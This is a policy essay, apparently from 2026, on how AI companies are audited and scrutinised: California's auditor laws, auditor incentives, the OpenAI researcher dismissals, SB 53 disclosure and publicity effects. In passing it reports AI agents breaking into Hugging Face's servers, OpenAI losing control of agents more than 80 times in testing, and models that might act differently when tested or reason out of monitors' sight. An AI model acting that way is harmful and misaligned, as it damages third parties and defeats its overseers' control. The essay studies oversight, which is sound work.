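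Access can also fail for simpler reasons. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI said that its own outside testers had confirmed the safeguards. Even a government body with great technical expertise therefore could not confirm the company's account of its most important repair.

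### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public.

Bank examiners and METR differ most in their power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand records and, if it dislikes what it finds, order a bank to change its practices or hold more capital. METR has the access that Anthropic grants it and can impose no penalty. In Bovens's terms, it can question and judge the company, but someone else has to impose the consequences. The board committee that receives evaluators' reports under the White House accord could impose them if its members are willing to delay a release on an evaluator's advice.

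Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. A bank has some choice of regulator, because it can operate under a state or a national charter, but it can't choose which examiners come or when. Research on banking suggests that who the examiner works for matters a good deal. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) studied state-chartered American banks that federal and state regulators examine in turn, on a schedule set by law. Because the same bank faced both kinds of examiner under the same rules, the economists could separate the examiner's severity from the bank's condition. Federal regulators lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state regulators. Where state regulators were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

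The economists found that the two kinds of regulator weighed local economic conditions differently, and that differences in resources explained some of the gap. They found no evidence that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired. This should make critics cautious about assuming that evaluators who might one day work for an AI company are already corrupt. But state regulators were more lenient even though they had legal authority and the banks could not change the examination schedule. An evaluator that can lose access by offending its host has at least as much reason to be lenient.

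The study covered periodic examinations, mostly of smaller banks, so it can't show how resident evaluators will behave at AI companies. But an outside body could borrow the study's design and assign METR, Apollo and other qualified evaluators to each company in turn, on a schedule the company could not alter. Readers could then compare the evaluators' verdicts on the same safety team and see whether one was consistently more lenient than the others. The company could also no longer get a gentler report by choosing who wrote it.

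## California's auditor laws and the evidence on who pays the auditor

California has begun to regulate who may audit AI companies, but it still lets each company choose and pay its auditor, or go without one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates an optional status for the most expert auditors. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

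Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat became far more honest when the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. The California laws let companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### What the two laws require

AB 1405 governs "covered" audits. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, these assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

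This definition may leave out some of the most useful work. An audit of whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework would probably count, because SB 53, the state's disclosure law, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A review of whether a model's risk is really low, like METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, might not count, because SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk.

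Registered auditors have to give the agency their operating procedures, list their qualifications and keep audit records for at least ten years. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law also forbids an auditor to:

- audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
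- evaluate its own earlier work;
- assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit;
- seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version lets them start as soon as the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes for a job there a reason to be lenient.

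The audit report goes to the company. It must cover the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, any deficiencies and how to fix them, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, a requirement that could discourage a company from withholding important records.

SB 813 adds the voluntary tier. An auditor can become an Independent Verification Organization (IVO) by showing the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing assessment methods. Every year an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. These reports could reveal that an IVO depends heavily on one company, but would not reduce that dependence.

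If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court could treat the audit as a sign of care and still find the company liable. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a model certified by a licensed private body took reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. That presumption would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final wording makes that reason much weaker.

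Neither law requires AI companies to obtain an audit. A separate California law, which the law firm WilmerHale describes on Mondaq, requires child safety audits of companion chatbots. Legislators have repeatedly proposed wider audit requirements and then removed them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). One draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols.

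### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September, nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027, instead of 1 January 2028, to publish its criteria for IVOs. It has until 1 December 2027, instead of the start of 2029, to do the main work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

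The order also asked state officials and outside experts whether California should go further, for example by placing independent auditors inside frontier companies. Their report, published in November, recommended compulsory oversight. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would give state regulators their unredacted findings.

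Two other recommendations address the auditor's independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies.

None of this is law yet. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

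The federal government is instead relying on companies to agree to audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies behind the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A company that hires its own auditor can usually also replace it.

### How a company can buy leniency without a bribe

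An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR takes no fees from those companies, but its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

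A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure to write a lenient report could be for an auditor that does take fees. Suppose the auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor an average of $300,000 (0.3 × $1 million). Suppose also that the state rechecks one audit in five and detects 80 per cent of the dishonestly lenient reports it rechecks. An auditor that writes one then has a 16 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to exceed about $1.9 million to make honesty more profitable. If someone else assigns the auditor's future clients regardless of what it reports, a harsh report costs it nothing, and a small penalty is enough to make honesty pay.

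Even honest auditors can give a company the answer it wants if the company can choose among them. If three auditors each recognise a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, one assigned at random would wrongly approve the model 20 per cent of the time. A company that consulted all three before hiring one would find at least one willing to approve it 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³).

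There is some evidence from the market for credit ratings, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies and its ratings rose to match. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, won a larger share of the market, the other two agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Both studies were observational, so other changes in the bond market may explain part of these results.

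### A market of licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way for governments to put this kind of competition to good use. Governments would decide what outcomes they want from AI companies and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper and more effective methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

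This proposal is attractive because governments struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier AI, and detailed laws go out of date quickly. A private regulator could pay higher salaries and would profit from inventing a better test. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November report, and SB 813 was originally close to this proposal. An early version of the bill would have had the attorney general license private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short.

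Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might compete by being lenient, and they rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. Checking results could work for common harms, such as fraud committed with a chatbot's help, but catastrophes are so rare that a lenient regulator could keep its licence and attract clients for years. The government would need another way to test regulators, such as planting faults for them to find.

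### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. The experiment tested what happens when polluters lose control over their auditors. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

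The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched these repeat measurements.

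The researchers also had staff take measurements at plants under the old system and found that it was corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the staff's measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, much as English ambulance crews' recorded times had clustered just below eight minutes.

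Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's main fault was its incentives rather than the character of the auditors it attracted.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate reports.

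The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment, for example, would not know how much of the benefit to expect.

### Which Gujarat features California has adopted

| Feature of the Gujarat experiment | California's two laws | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Plants had to have an audit | No such duty for AI companies | Compulsory for frontier developers |
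| Researchers assigned auditors at random | The company chooses | The state should consider assigning auditors |
| A common fund paid a fixed fee | The company pays | The company pays, plus a surcharge for public computing |
| Independent staff repeated some measurements | No routine rechecks | Regulators would receive unredacted findings |
| Accurate auditors earned more | No | Auditors could lose their licences for lacking independence or expertise |

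The two laws contain none of the five features. AB 1405's independence rules cover other ties between auditor and company, such as a recent job. An auditor's ordinary fee presumably doesn't count as a disqualifying interest, since otherwise no company could hire an auditor. The agency can investigate misconduct, but it will often depend on complaints, and a company that receives a flattering report has no reason to file one.

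The November recommendations come closer, especially in suggesting that the state assign auditors, but payment would still be a weak point. The state would collect a surcharge on audit fees and spend it on CalCompute, a public computing service. It could instead collect the whole fee and pay the auditor itself, which would break the financial link between company and auditor without costing taxpayers much.

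The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a central body would accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. A company that already faces outside review has some interest in such funding, because a good verdict is more believable when rivals cannot accuse the auditor of favouritism.

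### What a second visit can't settle

The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because anyone with the right instrument can measure the concentration of pollutants in a plant's smoke and compare it with the legal limit. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. A second auditor can rerun a test on the same saved model or check whether a monitor was switched on.

Whether a new model is safe enough to release depends on what attackers might try, whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how much risk is acceptable. Two careful auditors can read the same evidence and disagree, so disagreement shows little about whether either was dishonest.

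Suppose a repeat measurement differs sharply from an honest smoke reading 2 per cent of the time and from a falsified one 60 per cent of the time. A regulator that initially thought an auditor equally likely to be honest or dishonest would be 97 per cent sure of dishonesty after one sharp difference (0.60 ÷ 0.62). Now suppose a second opinion on a model's danger contradicts an honest auditor 20 per cent of the time and a lenient one 40 per cent of the time. Starting from the same even odds, the regulator would be only 67 per cent sure that the auditor was lenient after one contradiction (0.40 ÷ 0.60). If it imposed heavy penalties on that evidence, auditors would learn to write whatever they expected the next auditor to write.

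California could allow for this by having auditors separate their measurements from their judgements. The state could recheck a random sample of the measurements and tie some of the auditor's pay to the results, as in Gujarat. It could also compare how lenient auditors are in their judgements, as economists did with bank examiners, but with only a few frontier companies this comparison might take years.

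Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of firms able to measure their smoke, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, and companies trust even fewer with their secrets. If only three organisations qualified, a company might start courting all of them long before an audit.

The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could order them to close. California has no comparable power over AI models unless the legislature adopts the proposed emergency shutdown power. Without penalties, an honest report might only inform the company's managers.

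### Objections about standards

Business groups opposed the auditor bills mainly because the profession has no agreed standards. In a letter on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and liability for negligence. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett warned in testimony for the Chamber that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality and to distrust.

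The Chamber also objected to an earlier version of SB 813 that would have had a seven-member commission set standards. AI is used in fields as different as medicine, finance and transport, and the Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough about all of them. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

McNerney replied that independent experts and academics could write workable standards and adapt them as the technology changed. The Assembly committee read the industry's letter as an argument for the bills, reasoning that if audits were unreliable because nobody had decided who could conduct them or how, the state should decide. The final law partly met the Chamber's objection by replacing the commission with the Government Operations Agency and working groups open to outside experts. The Senate had passed SB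 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January. No senator voted against the final version in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

Companies could still face overlapping audits. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a draft federal bill would require audits twice a year by licensed organisations. Both bills let the developer choose the auditor. Under SB 813, California's agency must limit duplication by accepting work done under substantially similar requirements, such as international standards. Accepting this work saves money, but it gives companies a reason to look for the easiest standard that California will accept.

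The industry is right that nobody has a settled method for judging whether a frontier model is safe enough. That is a good reason not to treat an auditor's approval as a guarantee, and the liability clause in SB 813 does not treat it as one. The lack of a method does less to justify delaying audits of simpler matters, such as whether a company's monitors are running.

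## Public scrutiny and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Under AB 1405 an auditor reports to the company that hired it, so the public may never read the findings. Journalists, legislators and outside researchers still depend on what AI companies publish and on what employees are willing to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had been in close contact with outside evaluators. The three believe OpenAI punished them for their safety work. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

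### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain about them, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because other people do the searching and raise the problems voters care about, whereas a patrol can spend months on an agency that has done nothing wrong.

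Auditors and embedded evaluators look for problems themselves, while public scrutiny depends mostly on someone reporting them. This works well when the people harmed know about the harm and who is responsible. Hugging Face noticed the break-in on its own servers and reported it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But a test that is too weak to find a danger causes no immediate harm, and customers can't complain about a research model that the company never released. Usually only employees can report mistakes like these.

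Two OpenAI employees apparently warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about these warnings from 20 House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered their earlier questions in August. If the account is right, the public learned of the warnings only after the attack.

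The fewer people who know about a problem, the more it matters whether each of them feels able to speak. Suppose ten employees know that a test is badly flawed, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. If a colleague's dismissal halves everyone's willingness, the chance falls to 65 per cent. If only three employees know, the same halving reduces the chance from 49 per cent to 27 per cent.

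### The dismissals

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for a leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff called in several employees, including Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni says OpenAI suspected him of passing on the leak.

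About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for the outside investigation of the attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
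| Balesni | Preserving people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt |
| Wang | Safety research; promoted "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safety can catch up | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

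On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its researchers continue talking openly with safety researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as Mowshowitz quotes them.

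OpenAI replied the next day. In a note reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They did not address the request for clear rules on outside contact, which was the request outsiders could check most easily.

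OpenAI later told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

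### What the public evidence can settle

Nobody disputes that the three had pressed OpenAI on safety, that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt, or that the dismissals followed a search for a leak. The three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI has published no evidence that they did.

The two explanations could both be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and still be dismissed mainly because managers are tired of the criticism. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules but had criticised nobody, and only OpenAI has that evidence. Many outsiders distrust the company because of its history. In April 2024 it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking what he described as a harmless brainstorming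 document. That history is a reason to question the dismissals, but a company with valuable secrets will also have real leaks to punish.

The Safety and Security Committee is well placed to check whether the stated reasons for the dismissals hold up. It doesn't report to the executives who made the decision, and it could read the investigation file and announce its conclusion without publishing anyone's private messages. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, some of the same questions: what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

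OpenAI signed agreements with outside evaluators in November, which partly meets the researchers' first request. But staff may not speak freely to those evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an obvious interest in making this claim, and nobody has surveyed the staff. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's decision was justified, because employees can't tell what their colleagues did wrong.

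### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A few weeks earlier, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, not on a safety team. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. His central complaint was about the race itself, so it gave a board or regulator little specific rule-breaking to investigate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment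 science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's statement was more useful for holding the safety function accountable because it came from a person in charge of the work.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with getting three senators with very different views of AI behind one bill, which a decade of hearings had not done. Coxon surely deserves credit for much of the attention. The day after he resigned, a Republican congresswoman called for a special House session on AI. Within four days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed outside evaluators. He then testified at a New York City Council hearing, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after the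 speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them (Cattan and Nahmias, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*, 2026).

But much of the pressure had begun earlier. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for slower development. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in demanding more information about the Hugging Face attack (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026)), and a coalition of 15 states made similar demands. Governor Newsom signed California's auditor bills the day after Coxon resigned, but the state senate had held its final vote on one of them, SB 813, in August.

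The resignation was also partly a result of earlier scrutiny. Coxon told the Journal that the outside investigators' report on the attack had shaken him, and he left days after reading it. Most likely, the attack and the report caused the alarm, and Coxon spread it to people who would never read a technical report. Nobody can tell whether the two chief executives would have made their promises without him.

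### What California's SB 53 lets the public see

Insiders are less necessary when the law requires a company to publish information that outsiders can check. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires this of large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must disclose some information to the public and some only to the state.

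| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| The company's safety framework and any important changes to it | The public |
| A report on each new model, with a summary of its catastrophic risks | The public, with redactions |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | The same office; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
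| Employees' reports of serious danger or of breaches of the law | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |

If an incident poses an imminent threat to someone's life, the company must tell an authority within 24 hours. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that government bodies can verify.

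The law forbids a company to retaliate against staff who make protected reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so Coxon probably would not have qualified. It also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to organisations such as METR. Balesni discussed his monitoring proposal with a board member and a senior executive, which might count as a protected report if he reasonably believed that the danger was serious and specific. His conversations with Greenblatt would not count.

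The attack on Hugging Face was the first big case for California's incident rules, but state officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to require companies to monitor models for conduct like this during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

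The rules on published frameworks have made it easier for outsiders to scrutinize companies. In September, a nonprofit watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework calls for every new model to receive a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the documents OpenAI published for its three major releases after May. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but the Midas Project was able to raise the question from OpenAI's own documents,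 without a leak.

By early December, California had announced no fine under SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than two years' pay in the head of Preparedness job OpenAI advertised. The attorney general's lawsuit of 16 November instead makes its two claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, although it also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies. The lawsuit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, and no court has ruled on it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

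The investigation behind the lawsuit has already produced information that months of publicity had not. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

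### The AI Safety Index

Few customers or legislators will read a safety framework, so some organisations turn the published evidence into grades. The best known set is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence about eight companies on 35 indicators from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

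Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. No company got higher than a D in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is much more capable than people.

Grades like these are easy to understand, and a company that scores below its rival has a reason to improve, as the Wisconsin hospitals with published ratings did. But the index grades companies rather than their safety teams, and a low grade may reflect a decision that the team opposed. The experts also have to use judgement to turn very different kinds of evidence into a letter grade. SaferAI, which scored only published frameworks, placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

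The index's main weakness is that it misses much of what matters. OpenAI received its C+ about seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the panel could not have learned from any published document that the company was not running its monitors on tests such as ExploitGym. The July 2025 edition recorded that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI deserved credit for that, but the policy's publication was little guide to how the company would treat particular employees the following year. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more, even if its practices don't improve.

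### One press release and 210 inspections

The best evidence that publicity can change behaviour comes from workplace safety. From 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about workplaces with serious violations, generally when proposed fines exceeded a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this rule as a natural experiment, because workplaces just above the cut-off were much like those just below it but far more likely to get a press release.

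Johnson found that after an OSHA press release, inspectors recorded 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries there fell as well. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Each press release reported what an inspector had found, so Johnson's comparison of publicising a finding with making more inspections doesn't show that publicity can replace inspections. For AI, it supports letting auditors and embedded evaluators publish their findings much more than it supports relying on publicity where nobody has looked.

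Some of the effect would probably carry over, because there are only a few frontier companies and they watch one another closely. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and disclosed break-ins by its own models about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Johnson's results also suggest that employers were worried partly about how their workers would react. AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because a rival will often hire them.

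A poor safety test is much harder to recognise than the missing guardrails OSHA's inspectors could see. Suppose bad publicity would cost a company $50 million. If outsiders had an 80 per cent chance of discovering a fault, the expected cost of leaving it unfixed would be $40 million. With a 5 per cent chance, it would be $2.5 million, which may be less than the price of a better test. Harsher publicity would raise both figures, but it would also give the company a stronger reason to make discovery less likely.

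So publicity should work best on the parts of safety work that someone can verify, such as whether a company ran its monitors, reported incidents on time or published promised assessments. It will do little to improve a team's judgement about a danger that nobody outside has examined.

### The drawbacks of publicity

Public criticism, like the threat of lawsuits, gives companies a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably respond to the Midas Project's criticism by advising the company to remove the risk tiers from its framework. The state could discourage this by specifying what a framework must contain.

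Vivid dangers also get more publicity. After Coxon's posts, much of the discussion was about human extinction and a national "kill switch" for rogue AI, which Coxon expected to become obsolete quickly (Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*). Balesni and Korbak worried that new designs would let models reason without writing their thoughts down, a danger much harder to put in a headline. If that happens, monitors may not notice the next group of agents planning an attack. A safety team that worked mainly on whatever was in the news could easily neglect a problem like this.

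Some disclosures do harm, and a model's design is again the hard case, because it is a trade secret but also evidence of whether anyone will be able to monitor the model. Letting staff give this evidence to a regulator confidentially would protect most of the secret. SB 53 already lets some employees do this, though the attorney general's office would need enough technical expertise to understand the evidence.

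Finally, public scrutiny discourages candour inside the company. Safety staff need to be able to write that a test looks worthless or that a launch worries them, and they will write this less often if they expect it to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. They may talk by phone instead, or use an app that deletes their messages. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect people from hackers, but they also destroy evidence. If the Signal chats with Greenblatt had survived, they might have shown whether OpenAI's suspicions were justified.

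## Safety staff in a public agency and in a private firm: NASA and Boeing

Safety staff may also keep quiet in an organisation that must make many of its records public. Official investigators found this at NASA, the US space agency, after it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. Later investigations found similar problems at Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliner crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Comparing a public agency with a private firm helps to show which weaknesses come from the profit motive and which can affect any safety team.

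### Challenger and the missing safety staff

Challenger broke up because hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and the rocket's manufacturer, Thiokol, held a teleconference on whether it was too cold to fly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite safety staff. The team that made key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either. After many hours of testimony, the commission realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

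At Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center, safety offices reported to managers whose work they were supposed to check. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of these employees spent 25 per cent of their time on the Shuttle's quality and reliability, and another spent 10 per cent. NASA had declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, and Marshall's safety workforce shrank as the number of flights grew.

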